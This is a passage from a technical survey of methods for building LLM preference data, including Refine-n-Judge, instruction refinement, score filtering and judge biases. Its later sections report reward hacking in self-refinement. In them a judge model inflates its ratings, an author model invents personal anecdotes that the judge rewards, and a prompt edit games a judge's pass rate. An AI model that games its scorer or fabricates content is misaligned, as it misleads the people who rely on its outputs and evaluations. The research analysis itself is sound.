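Rejected answers that score two standard deviations below the mean give the best result in every column. But for Llama-3 Instruct, answers at the mean work almost as well, so avoiding the very worst answer matters more than choosing one at an exact score. Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, because pairing the highest-scoring answer with the lowest gave the lowest training loss but worse models. The worst of 200 answers may also often be broken in some obvious way, in which case the model learns little from telling it apart from a good one.

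Their practical method pairs the highest-scoring of all the samples with the lowest-scoring of five random ones. They use the lowest of five to approximate a score two standard deviations below the mean, although for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 below. With 400 samples per prompt, this method reached 49.1%, compared with 42.0% for pairing the highest with the lowest of all the samples. An earlier team had reached 48.2% by pairing the highest and lowest of five samples, so using 80 times as many samples gained about one point.

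Pukdee and colleagues put figures on their trade-off between wider margins and narrower coverage. They assume a perfect selector that picks the best of $N$ answers, and pair it with an independent answer from the same source. Let $F(y)$ be the share of that source's answers that are no better than $y$. The reward model then learns to separate answers $y$ and $y'$ by roughly

$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}.$$

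The separation between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is about 2.4 points when $N=4$ and 9.4 when $N=16$. Wider separation makes the ranking easier to learn, but the data's coverage of other comparisons can shrink exponentially with $N$.

They recommend large batches when labels are scarce and small ones when labels are easy to get. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 best-of-16 pairs gave about the same accuracy as 8,192 best-of-2 pairs, though the best-of-2 pairs needed half as many generated answers. In a synthetic test with 131,072 pairs, best-of-2 beat best-of-8 by up to ten points, but they saw no such reversal on real data.

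The formula also means that a reward model separates two answers more easily when the source produces many answers of intermediate quality. In a safety experiment, Pukdee and colleagues found that including more low-scoring answers improved accuracy, while including more high-scoring ones reduced it. Refining every weak answer would shift the data towards higher scores, so developers who train a reward model on refined answers may benefit from keeping some mediocre drafts.

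## Refine-n-Judge: one model rewrites the answers and decides which are better

Unlike CLAIR, Refine-n-Judge checks whether each rewrite is better than the answer it replaced, but it uses the same model to write and check the rewrite. Cayir, Tao and colleagues at Meta (2025) designed it to improve existing training datasets without human labels or a separate reward model. They used Llama 3.3-70B, one of Meta's open models, for both tasks.

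### From one answer to a chain

The pipeline starts with a prompt and an answer, usually from a public dataset. The model writes feedback on the answer's accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, then uses it to rewrite the answer. In a separate prompt, the model scores the old and new answers out of ten on each of the five criteria and totals the scores. If the rewrite scores higher, the model refines it in the next round. If the old answer scores higher, the pipeline discards the rewrite and stops. The process runs for at most ten rounds.

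The chain is also supposed to end when a rewrite is about as good as the previous answer. But under the prompt, a tie goes to whichever answer appears second, and the order alternates, so some tied rewrites will be accepted.

A chain with three accepted rewrites ranks four answers, which gives three pairs if only neighbours are compared, or six if every answer is compared with every other. The discarded rewrite could supply another pair, as the rejected answer. Cayir and colleagues present these chains as preference data, but the fine-tuning they report trains a model to imitate the final answer to each prompt and doesn't use the pairs. The judge's labels are therefore untested in DPO.

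Most chains are short. On 78,000 prompts from TULU, a public collection of instructions and answers, 71% of chains had one or two answers and fewer than 4% had five or more, but it is unclear whether these counts include the original answer. If they cover only refined answers, as in the chart's caption, the judge never rejected a first rewrite. If they also include the original, as the axis label suggests, 36% of chains have no accepted rewrite.

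### Refinement with and without the judge

Cayir and colleagues tested whether the judge helps by comparing the pipeline with one that keeps rewriting without checking whether the answers improve. GPT-4 picked the better final answer. Neither pipeline clearly won after two or three rounds, but the pipeline with the judge won up to 72.5% of comparisons as the number of rounds grew.

This result isn't circular, because GPT-4 had no part in building the chains. But it may come more from stopping early than from good judgement. Most judged chains end after one or two rewrites, so the comparison at ten rounds is mostly between an early rewrite and a tenth one. The paper's example of unchecked refinement is a one-sentence description of summer that gets wordier with each rewrite. A fixed limit of two rounds might avoid most of this damage without a judge, as the near-even result at two rounds suggests.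 Cayir and colleagues didn't compare their full pipeline with such a limit.

Refine-n-Judge also compares answers within the same chain. The fifth rewrite beat the second 81% of the time with the judge and 33% without it. The paper doesn't name the evaluator for this comparison, but it gives GPT-4 as the default. If Llama was the evaluator instead, the 81% would be close to circular, because Llama had already preferred each rewrite from the third to the fifth over the one before it.

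Even with GPT-4 as evaluator, much of the result follows from accepting only rewrites the judge prefers. Suppose a refiner has no skill, so each rewrite is equally likely to be one step better or one step worse than the previous answer, and the judge is right 80% of the time.

1. Of the rewrites that the judge accepts, 80% are better than the answer they replaced.
2. The fifth rewrite is better than the second if at least two of the three steps between them were improvements, which happens in 90% of chains that get that far.
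3. A separate evaluator that is also right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would prefer the fifth rewrite in 74% of these chains.
4. Without the judge, it would prefer the fifth rewrite 50% of the time.

The surviving chains do improve, but the improvement comes from the judge's filtering. Only 1% to 4% of chains on the TULU prompts reached a fifth accepted rewrite, whereas the unchecked pipeline produces a fifth rewrite for every prompt. The 33% figure is more informative because filtering doesn't affect it. It suggests that Llama's later rewrites usually made answers worse, at least as judged by GPT-4.

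A comparison with repeated sampling is harder to interpret. The same model answered each prompt ten times and picked its best answer, and GPT-4 preferred the refined answer to that pick 98.4% of the time. On three datasets, the refined answer beat a single unrefined answer in only 84.8% to 89.0% of comparisons. The best of ten should be harder to beat than a single answer, so either the prompts differed or the model was poor at picking its best answer. Poor selection would be a problem for Refine-n-Judge, which relies on the same model's judgement.

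One comparison in the paper uses an outside standard of correctness instead of a judge's preference. On a task where the model must give the acronym of a title, accuracy was 81.2% with the pipeline and 74.8% for single attempts. As with *Self-Refine*, the gain looks much smaller when answers are checked this way than when a judge compares them.

Cayir and colleagues also started the pipeline from deliberately bad answers, such as the claim that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach. GPT-4's truthfulness scores rose by 92%, and padded answers became 52% shorter. The loop can therefore repair obvious faults, and it doesn't always make answers longer. These results don't show whether it improves answers that are already decent.

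### How often the judge repeats its verdict

To check the judge's consistency, the team showed it each pair of successive answers ten more times in random order. It again chose the first rewrite over the original every time, but agreement with its earlier choices fell to about 80% within four refinements. Agreement was near 50%, close to chance, when it compared the last accepted answer with the rewrite that ended the chain.

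An agreement rate of 80% could mean that the judge is slightly unreliable on every pair. It could also mean that agreement is perfect on 60% of pairs and the judge picks at random on the other 40%, since $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.5=0.8$. In that case, 40% of the labels at that point in the chain carry no information. Once the judge is picking at random, each new rewrite has an even chance of acceptance, and the chain accepts an average of one more before it stops.

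Guessed labels do little harm when the model only imitates the final answer, because either of two nearly equal answers will do. They matter more in preference pairs, because DPO initially gives a guessed label the same weight as a certain one. A developer should probably drop the late pairs or collect several verdicts on each. Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote and having a different model do the later rewrites.

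Pairing the original answer with the final one would give more reliable labels, but the original comes from the dataset and the final answer from Llama, so the two differ consistently in style. DPO can exaggerate such differences, a problem seen in the CLAIR experiments.

The same change of writer may explain part of the perfect agreement on the first step, where Llama compares its own text with the dataset's answer. From the second rewrite on, Llama wrote both answers, so a preference for its own writing has less effect, although its ratings of its own text could also become more generous over the rounds. Real improvement probably explains most of the first verdicts, since an evaluator that was presumably GPT-4 also preferred the first rewrite 94% of the time. Starting from Llama's own answers instead of the dataset's would help to separate self-preference from real improvement.

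A judge can agree with itself every time and still be inaccurate, for example by always picking the longer answer. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested Llama 3.3-70B on about 200 pairs in which the worse answer has some superficial appeal. Llama picked the better answer 66.5% of the time with a plain prompt, and 58.5% of the time (counting ties as errors) with a scoring sheet that shares four of Refine-n-Judge's five criteria. On ordinary chatbot answers, the same sheet slightly raised Llama's agreement with people, from 65.0% to 67.2%.

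The order of the answers can also affect verdicts. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) showed pairs of answers to judges from four open model families in both orders. Swapping the order reversed the verdict in 55.4% of cases overall and 47.3% for Llama 3.1. A judge that weighs only the content, however noisily, can't average more than 50%, because if it picks its preferred answer with probability $p$, it reverses with probability $2p(1-p)$. Soumik found almost no position bias in Llama 3.3, but that test used two identical answers. Refine-n-Judge alternates the order, which stops position from favouring rewrites overall but doesn't make any single verdict more reliable.

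### Results after fine-tuning

Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on TULU's original answers and on the pipeline's final answers. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which each of four judges preferred the model trained on the final answers.

| Evaluator | Llama 3.1-8B | Llama 3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 61.6 | 68.5 |
| Gemini | 64.2 | 69.2 |
| Claude | 62.1 | 70.9 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 69.3 | 72.1 |

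All four judges favour the refined data, so the result doesn't depend on Llama's judgments. But the 8B model was trained on refined answers from a model almost nine times its size, and training on a stronger model's answers often helps. The paper includes no model trained on Llama 3.3-70B's unrefined answers to the same prompts, so its results can't separate the effect of refinement from the effect of using a stronger model. This objection doesn't apply in the same way to the 70B model, which was trained on its own rewrites.

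The gains on AlpacaEval 2 were smaller than these win rates suggest. The 8B model's length-corrected score was 34.8% after training on the original answers and 37.5% after training on the refined ones. For the 70B model, the scores were 51.7% and 54.3%. Both gains are only about one standard error.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the 8B model's 61.6% in direct comparison implies an AlpacaEval 2 score of about 46%. On the original AlpacaEval, which has no length correction, the same calculation gives 86%, close to the actual 84.8%. Length is a plausible explanation, since the model trained on refined answers may win direct comparisons partly by writing more. This is only suggestive because the two benchmarks also use different opponents, and the paper doesn't report the fine-tuned models' answer lengths.

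The paper's text and tables often disagree.

| Result | In the text | In the tables |
|---|---|---|
| 8B win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 70% | 61.6% |
| 70B win rate, GPT-4 as judge | 75% | 68.5% |
| 8B win rate, Llama as judge | above 70% | 69.3% |
| 70B win rate, Llama as judge | up to 80.1% | 72.1% |
| 70B score on AlpacaEval | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| 70B score on AlpacaEval 2 | 53.0% | 54.3% |

Refine-n-Judge uses the figure 74% for two different results. In the abstract, it is how often GPT-4 preferred models trained on the refined data. In the introduction, it is how often GPT-4 preferred the pipeline to refinement alone, but the results section gives at most 72.5% for that comparison. The abstract's 19% gain on MT-Bench matches the 8B model's rise from 6.3 to 7.5, but 6.3 is the model's score before any fine-tuning, and training on the original answers raised it to 6.9. Some of these numbers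 may come from an earlier run. Where the text and tables disagree, the text gives the more favourable figure in all but one case.

### Does Llama favour a model trained on its own rewrites?

With Llama as the judge, the 8B model's win rate is 69.3%, which is 6.7 points above the average from the other three judges. For the 70B model, the gap is only 2.6 points. Llama wrote and approved the refined answers, so it might favour responses from models trained on them because they resemble its own.

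Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Preference Leakage*. Preference leakage occurs when a judge overrates a "student" model because the student learned from data written by the judge or a related model. It differs from ordinary self-preference, in which a judge overrates its own answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3-70B each answer 30,000 prompts, fine-tuned students on each set of answers, and had the same three models compare the students.

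On AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o preferred its own student to Gemini's in 55.1% of comparisons, while Gemini preferred GPT-4o's student in 36.8%. To score the leakage, Li and colleagues first average the two judges' win rates for each student. They then calculate the percentage by which each judge's win rate for its own student exceeds that student's average. The score is the mean of the two percentages, which is 18.4% here. The table averages these scores over AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

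| Pair of judges | Mistral-7B students | Qwen-2.5-14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o | −0.1 | 1.7 |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 | −3.5 | 0.9 |

A score shows that two judges disagree in favour of their own students, but not which judge is biased. If we treat each score as roughly the sum of the two judges' biases, the first three rows for Mistral give biases of about 20 for Gemini, 4 for GPT-4o and −4 for Llama. Human labels on 100 questions also ranked Gemini as the most biased towards its students and Llama as the least. The same Llama model showed little or no bias here, which is evidence against leakage as the main reason for Llama's 69.3%.

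However, Llama also decided which rewrites to keep in Refine-n-Judge, so the training data may contain more of whatever qualities it overrates. In a related test, the leakage score was 5.2% when GPT-4o and Gemini only labelled pairs of answers for DPO, compared with 23.6% when student models imitated their answers. A judge's choices alone can apparently pass on some bias, though much less than its writing does.

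Studies of whether judges favour models from their own family suggest a small effect for Llama, if any. Awuni and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers, so that a strong model's good answers wouldn't look like favouritism. Judges gave their own family between 3.4 points (Llama) and 8.4 points (Gemma) more support than other judges did. This may be partly because text from their own family was more familiar. It was about twice as predictable per token to them, and accounting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. *Play Favorites* (2025) also controlled for quality, and found family bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Even if Llama judges do favour their own family, the effect should mostly cancel out in each Refine-n-Judge comparison, because both fine-tuned models are Llamas.

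Evidence on newer judges is mixed. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 did not consistently favor their own model families when judging. But on one of the paper's two measures, each judge scored its own family five or six points higher than the other judge did.

Judges' preference for longer answers fits the 8B results at least as well as leakage does. Soumik gave judges 50 pairs in which the longer answer added words but no new facts, and scored each judge by the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one. Llama 3.3-70B had the strongest preference for length, at +0.44. Two Gemini models scored +0.40 and +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. In the Refine-n-Judge comparison of 8B models, Llama was also the most favourable judge, followed by Gemini, with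 Claude and GPT-4 close together at the bottom. The 70B results don't follow this order, but the judges differ by less there. Formatting is a weaker explanation, because Gemini and Claude favoured markdown formatting, such as headings and lists, more strongly than Llama did.

To test one of these explanations, an unrelated model could rewrite both answers in a neutral style before the judges see them. When Li and colleagues did this, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Matching the answers for length would test the other. Neither explanation is likely to account for the whole result, since three judges from other companies also preferred the refined data. The size of Llama's extra preference is also uncertain. By the figures in the paper's text, its lead over GPT-4 is about five points for the 70B model and may be close to zero for the 8B model.

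Leakage is a greater concern for SynPO and SGPO, because their models learned from GPT-4 Turbo's writing and GPT-4 Turbo then judged them on AlpacaEval 2. Li and colleagues found that three Vicuna models, which had learned from GPT models' answers, ranked on average 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2 than on LMArena, where people vote. If GPT-4 Turbo's bias is similar to the 4 points estimated for GPT-4o, leakage could explain only a small part of SynPO's overall gain. But it could explain much of the seven- or eight-point lead over Self-Rewarding, if SynPO's models picked up more of GPT-4 Turbo's style than Self-Rewarding's did.

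## Refining instructions until the answers pass a reward threshold

The pipelines described so far rewrite answers. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) instead rewrite the instruction and have the model answer the new version. They argue that some answers are bad because the question was bad, and that rewriting the answer can only partly fix this. For example, one instruction in UltraFeedback is "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" Nothing identifies the monkey or the needle, and the model made up two lengths, 2 cm and 2.5 cm, so a preference between those answers teaches it very little.

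### How the loop works

1. The model in training writes two answers, and the reward model ArmoRM scores both.
2. If the lower score is at least 0.13, the pair enters the dataset, with the higher scorer as the chosen answer.
3. If not, GPT-4o rates the instruction from 1 to 5 on clarity, specificity, completeness, safety, answerability, conciseness and consistency of format. It adds a short note on each, then uses the notes to rewrite the instruction.
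4. The model writes two answers to the new instruction, and the loop repeats for up to three revisions.

GPT-4o rewrote the monkey question as a request for the typical length of needles that vets use in monkeys' ears. The new answers gave lengths of about an inch and named the procedures.

Lee and colleagues applied this method to 32,000 UltraFeedback instructions to train Llama3-8B and Mistral-7B. The lower score in each pair rose on average from 0.100 to 0.114. This is still below the 0.13 threshold, so many of the revised instructions must have failed too.

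The paper describes the threshold both as the top 30% of initial scores and as a level that sends about 30% of instructions for revision, but these descriptions are incompatible. If only 30% of single answers pass, at most 30% of pairs can pass, so at least 70% of instructions need revision. The scores fit the first description better. If 70% of pairs had passed at the start, the lower scores in the remaining pairs would have to average 0.03 or less to bring the overall average down to 0.100.

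Revising an instruction changes the prompt, and reward-model scores aren't strictly comparable between prompts. ArmoRM was trained partly on absolute ratings, which should make its scores more comparable, but some of the rise in scores could still come from asking questions whose answers it tends to score highly.

### Why the lower score matters

An instruction passes only if both of the model's answers to it reach the reward threshold. Suppose the answers to one instruction score 0.20 and 0.12, and the answers to another score 0.135 and 0.13. GPT-4o revises the first instruction because the 0.12 answer falls short, even though that pair has a much higher average, and leaves the second alone. A method that targeted the average could succeed by improving the good answers without fixing the worst ones.

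Lee and colleagues want fewer terrible answers because a model soon stops learning much from a pair whose rejected answer is obviously broken. But raising only the rejected answer's score would narrow the gap between the two answers, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* concludes that the quality of rejected answers matters comparatively little. Instruction refinement is therefore more promising if it improves the chosen answers too.

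There is some evidence that refining instructions improves preference data. Llama3-8B answered each of 1,500 sampled instructions up to 16 times. For instructions that rated well on the seven criteria, the best of 16 answers scored 0.150 on average and the worst 0.092. For poorly rated instructions, the averages were 0.128 and 0.063. The two groups may also differ in difficulty, but revising instructions raised both the best and the worst scores, especially for the poorly rated group.

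### Four chances to pass

The loop allows up to four attempts per instruction, the original and three revisions. If every pair has a 30% chance of passing and revision does not change that chance, the share of instructions that pass within $n$ independent attempts is $1-0.7^n$.

| Attempts allowed | Instructions that pass |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 51% |
| 3 | 66% |
| 4 | 76% |

The pass rate more than doubles through luck alone. Retrying helps less when some instructions are more likely to pass than others. If half of them pass 10% of the time and half pass 50%, the rate still starts at 30% but reaches only 64%.

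The study's figures allow a rough estimate of how much retrying could have raised scores. The best and worst of 16 answers to the same instruction differ by about 0.06, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.017 if scores are normally distributed. If every pair had a 30% chance of passing, retrying would raise the average lower score by about 0.011, most of the observed 0.014 increase. However, a threshold at the top 30% of all scores implies that scores vary much more between instructions than within one, so some instructions nearly always pass and others almost never do. Retrying then adds only about 0.003.

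A direct control would run the same loop without revising the instructions. Whenever a pair failed, the model would answer the original instruction again, up to the same limit of four attempts, and training would use the resulting pairs. Lee and colleagues report no such control. A simpler check would be to keep the final instructions but replace the answers that passed with newly generated ones, since any luck that helped the old answers pass wouldn't carry over.

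Comparisons of this kind exist for refined answers, with mixed results. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared *Self-Refine* with sampling repeatedly and taking the most common answer on mathematics problems, allowing both methods the same number of generated tokens. *Self-Refine* did significantly worse, even with the largest model in the study, which had 7 billion parameters. On tool-use tasks, however, *RubricRefine* (2026) reports that one round of revision with targeted feedback improved results more than drawing four extra independent samples and scoring them on the same criteria.

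The closest thing to a control for instruction refinement is an experiment that Lee and colleagues ran to test their criteria. GPT-4o revised every instruction once, with no threshold and no retries. After DPO on the resulting pairs, Llama3-8B had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 19.5%, compared with 11.9% for the original instructions and 18.8% for the full loop. Retrying therefore can't be the main reason the trained model improved, and the threshold may be unnecessary. When GPT-4o revised the instructions once without the ratings and notes, the win rate was 16.2%.

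### Results after training

The table gives length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates, first with the original instructions and then with the refined ones. The second scorer is an older reward model from the OpenAssistant project.

| Set-up | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, main experiment | 11.9 → 18.8 | 15.9 → 20.3 |
| Mistral-7B, main experiment | 13.0 → 14.6 | 16.8 → 17.4 |
| Llama3-8B, second scorer labels the pairs | 11.7 → 13.9 | 12.3 → 13.3 |
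| Llama3-8B, second scorer does everything | 16.6 → 17.2 | 8.1 → 13.8 |
| Llama3-8B, fine-tuned Llama revises the instructions | 17.6 → 19.0 | 14.9 → 17.1 |

Refinement helped in all ten comparisons, including the four with a different scorer, so the gain doesn't depend entirely on ArmoRM. The size of the gain is much less certain, because Llama3-8B trained with DPO on original instructions reached 11.9% in one experiment and 17.6% in another with nominally the same settings. Using the higher baseline would eliminate most of the headline 6.9-point gain.

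In a separate comparison, rewriting the answers with *Self-Refine* gave 11.8%, about the same as leaving the data unchanged. Generic paraphrasing of the instructions gave 9.8%, so rewording alone doesn't help.

The gains were smaller when Lee and colleagues used medical data and tested the model on questions with known answers. Accuracy rose from 53.4% to 53.7% on MedQA and from 49.6% to 50.2% on MedMCQA. Accuracy on PubMedQA rose from 19.6% to 25.4%, but both scores are below the roughly 33% expected from guessing randomly among its three answers (yes, no and maybe), so the model was probably failing to answer in the required form.

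People also checked 30 instructions with their answers. In 76.7% of cases, their majority verdict matched ArmoRM's on whether to revise, and in 71.4% it matched on which answer was better. With so few cases, either figure could be off by about 15 percentage points.

### What happens to the awkward questions

Low scores can come from a weakness in the model as well as in the instruction. A good reply to the monkey question would say that the length is impossible to know without more information. The model invented an answer instead, and the loop replaced the question. Users will keep asking questions like that, and the training data now has one fewer example of how to handle them.

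GPT-4o replaced another instruction, about how to chop vegetables with a corkscrew, with one to hold a knife securely and chop carrots, onions and peppers on a stable board. A model trained on the original instruction could have learned to explain that a corkscrew is the wrong tool. In a milder case, GPT-4o changed "Create a sentence using five synonyms" to a request for five synonyms for "happy", which removed the need to choose a word.

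Lee and colleagues asked people to compare 60 instructions before and after revision. A majority saw the same intent in 66.7% of them, a minor shift in 21.7% and a major shift in 8.3%, with no majority for the rest. They conclude that 88.4% kept the core task. This is reassuring about most revisions, but those outside the 88.4% may include many of the instructions on which the model most needed training.

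To check whether revision made the instructions easier, the team used Instruction-Following Difficulty, which compares how hard an answer is to predict with and without the instruction. The average rose slightly, from 0.642 to 0.682, which they take as a sign that the instructions had not become easier. But the answers changed along with the instructions, and a predictable answer can still be wrong, so the measure can't show whether the new task was easier for the model to do well.

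Trained models also improved on most groups of harder benchmark questions, although few benchmark questions are as ill-formed as those GPT-4o repaired. A better test would give both trained models vague questions and questions with false premises, and have people judge the replies. Training on refined instructions may also make models worse at following strict formats. When asked to list the people, organisations and places in a news article as structured data, the model trained on refined instructions added entries such as "job opportunities", while the other model followed the format.

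Other developers already rewrite prompts at scale. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, describes regenerating prompts from public preference datasets into "high-quality instructions", which the model then answers. It would reduce the risk to keep some of the awkward original prompts and pair them with answers that ask for clarification or correct the premise.

### Filtering public datasets by score

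A developer can also use scores to discard pairs instead of revising them. Djuhera and colleagues tested this on the five public datasets they had rescored. They removed every pair whose recorded preference disagreed with the scores from their reward model, FsfairX (20–30% of pairs in four of the datasets), and trained two models on the rest. The table gives average scores over 14 benchmarks, before and after filtering.

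| Dataset | Approximate size | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TuluDPO | 273,000 | 54.0 → 54.9 | 59.6 → 60.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 60,000 | 51.4 → 52.9 | 58.4 → 59.0 |
| ORPO | 44,000 | 52.1 → 53.0 | 58.5 → 59.1 |
| HelpSteer | 11,000 | 50.4 → 51.4 | 57.0 → 58.6 |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 55,000 | 50.2 → 50.6 | 58.1 → 58.8 |

All ten averages rose by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Most of these benchmarks have known answers, so the gains don't depend on another model's ratings. Removing the same number of pairs at random would show whether using smaller datasets contributed to the gains.

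Score filtering didn't work as well on a mixture of all five datasets. By itself, it gave averages of 51.7 for Llama and 57.8 for Qwen, below unfiltered TuluDPO. Llama's accuracy on MATH was 13.8%, compared with 22.7% when trained on TuluDPO. Filtering can change the balance of tasks as well as the accuracy of the labels, which may explain the drop. When Djuhera and colleagues also selected for prompt quality and restored under-represented tasks, the averages rose to 56.0 and 62.1, with 30% fewer pairs than TuluDPO.

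The size of the score gap was a poor guide to which pairs to keep. On HelpSteer3, a newer dataset, keeping only pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher than the rejected one raised the averages by 0.7 and 0.4 points, but keeping only pairs with large gaps lowered them by 1.1 and 0.7 points.

### When the scorer and the label disagree

A disagreement between the label and the scorer doesn't by itself show which is wrong. If the recorded labels and the scorer are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, they will disagree on about 25% of pairs. They would disagree about as often if one were always right and the other were right 75% of the time.

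Removing disputed pairs can help even if the scorer is no better than the labels. In the first case, 97% of the remaining labels are correct, up from 85%. Flipping the disputed labels would simply replace the old labels with the scorer's, and accuracy would stay at 85%. Flipping helps only if the scorer is more accurate than the labels. (Removal works less well if the two tend to make the same mistakes.)

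Yeh and Li (2025) found a similar pattern in practice in *Clean First, Align Later*. They had six reward models vote on the labels in four datasets, then trained Llama3-8B with DPO. Removing pairs whose labels the majority disputed raised the trained model's average score from a separate reward model on all four datasets, while flipping those labels lowered it on three. The exception was Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, where *RLTHF* (2025) also reports a benefit from flipping the 25% of labels that a model disputed. The human labels in that dataset may be noisy enough for a good scorer to improve on them.

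Code-Preference-Pairs offers a partial check on FsfairX. The dataset's creator made the rejected answers by inserting bugs into working code, so the better answer is known. FsfairX's scores matched these labels more often than they matched the others. This is evidence that FsfairX can detect broken code, but not that it can tell which of two competent essays is better.

UltraFeedback is harder to interpret. GPT-4 rated its answers, and Djuhera and colleagues cite only 59–68% human agreement with those ratings. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, so it isn't an independent check. Yet *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats labels derived from UltraFeedback's overall scores as nearly free of noise and uses them as ground truth.

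To check their choice of scorer, Djuhera and colleagues compared FsfairX with Skywork on two datasets and found similar distributions of score gaps. But two scorers can produce similar distributions even if their scores contradict the labels on different pairs. Blind human comparisons of a sample of such pairs, with ties allowed, would show how many labels were wrong and how many pairs had no clear winner.

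## Essay editing and translation: self-ratings checked against people and references

Few of the experiments so far had people judge whether refined answers were better. Two studies from 2024 compared a model's ratings of its own rewrites with an outside standard. One used human graders, and the other used reference translations, a word-matching program and known answers to mathematics problems, with a small human check. In both, the self-ratings rose faster than the outside measure, which sometimes didn't rise at all. The models tested, mainly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now several generations old.

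Researchers call it reward hacking when a system raises its score by exploiting the scorer's mistakes instead of doing the task better. The term usually describes training, but reward hacking can also happen without any change to a model's weights. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a case where an edited prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary the judge favoured, but the system became no more precise at its task of finding defects.

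### Editing college essays

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. Acting as judge, a model commented on an essay and rated it from 1 to 10 for conventions (grammar and punctuation), depth, details and style, and overall. Acting as author, the same model then used the comments and ratings to rewrite the essay. Each new version replaced the old one whatever its score, and the cycle ran five times.

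The author and the judge could each see either one or three previous rounds, which gave four settings. Across these settings, each model produced 92 chains, with 460 rewritten essays in total.

The team hired 23 native English speakers with a background in the humanities and gave them the same rubric. Three of them graded each essay, and nobody graded two essays from the same chain. An "offline" judge also scored the essays. This was the same model with the same rubric, but it saw one essay at a time and had no part in the editing.

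GPT-3.5 and the human graders gave the original essays similar scores. Over the rounds of rewriting, GPT-3.5's scores climbed well above the human ones and levelled off, while the human scores fell in the last round. GPT-4 also overrated its rewrites, but by less. The human scores were below GPT-4's in the middle rounds and then rose. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

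For GPT-3.5, people and the judge agreed strongly only on conventions, where both sets of scores kept rising. On depth, details and style, the human scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or fell in later rounds. Grammar has fairly clear rules, and a model that can spot a mistake can usually fix it. When asked for more depth, a model can more easily get by with text that only seems deeper.

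In one of the published GPT-3.5 chains, for example, a student recalls a choral speaking practice that hardly anyone attended, and learns that a leader should inspire people instead of forcing them. The judge rated originality as well as the four qualities above, and the table averages all five ratings.

| Version | Average rating | Main change from the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8 | |
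| Rewrite 1 | 7.6 | New wording throughout |
| Rewrite 2 | 8.6 | Two sentences of general reflection at the end |
| Rewrite 3 | 8.0 | None |
| Rewrite 4 | 8.6 | More reflection, and the student's closing joke is gone |
| Rewrite 5 | 8.0 | Still more reflection |

In the third round, the author resubmitted its second rewrite unchanged. The judge repeated its previous praise word for word but lowered the rating for details from 9 to 7, so the ratings were noisy as well as generous. The judge also asked for specifics about how the student had built trust. The author then added a passage about "leadership philosophy" but no specifics, and the rating for details rose to 8.

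In a GPT-4 chain, the judge's feedback on an essay about happiness was to add personal anecdotes. The author invented a difficult semester "during my college years" and later a lawyer friend called Lisa, although the essay was supposed to be by a college applicant. The judge raised its depth rating from 7 to 9 and praised the first anecdote. Human graders saw only the finished essays and couldn't know that the stories were false. Some of GPT-4's better agreement with people may therefore come from fabrications that both the judge and the graders rewarded.

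### Why the offline judge stayed closer to people

GPT-3.5's offline scores stayed close to the human ones. The offline judge was the same model, so a bias toward its own prose should have inflated these scores too. The inflation seems to have come from the editing history instead.

A judge that can see the history can reward the author for appearing to follow its earlier feedback. Seeing its earlier ratings may also lead it to rate the next version higher. An offline judge rates the essay without this history, as the human graders did.

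Pan and colleagues propose a different mechanism. The same model acts as author and judge, and as the two roles share more history, they may both interpret the rubric incorrectly in the same way. The author would then make changes that only this judge would score as improvements. Results from the four settings offer some support for this. When both roles were given the same number of previous rounds, the judge's scores diverged from the human scores, and the gap was wider with three rounds than with one. When one role was given more rounds than the other, the gap was not statistically significant.

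The judge's memory alone does not easily explain that result, because a judge that saw three rounds had just as much history when the author saw only one. But each setting contained only 23 chains per model, so a sizeable gap could still miss statistical significance. The comparison with the offline judge is the firmer finding and is easier to act on, since a developer can rate each version in a new conversation.

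### Bias and distance skewness

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) tested six models on translation, constrained writing and mathematics. Each model wrote an answer, then spent up to ten rounds listing the answer's faults and rewriting it. Unlike in the essay study, a rewrite replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. The model also saw only the latest version and feedback, so a long shared history can't explain these results.

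They define self-bias as a model's average overrating of its own answers:

$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i-q_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the model's score for answer $i$ and $q_i$ is the answer's true quality. This is the average scoring error, $\bar e$, from the earlier split of a score into quality and error. A positive value means that the model overrates itself.

An average of zero can hide lopsided errors. If a model overrates three answers by one point each and underrates a fourth by three points, its bias is zero even though it overrates most of its answers. Distance skewness detects this. Write $x_i=s_i-q_i$ for the error on answer $i$, and add up two quantities over every pairing of answers, including each answer with itself:

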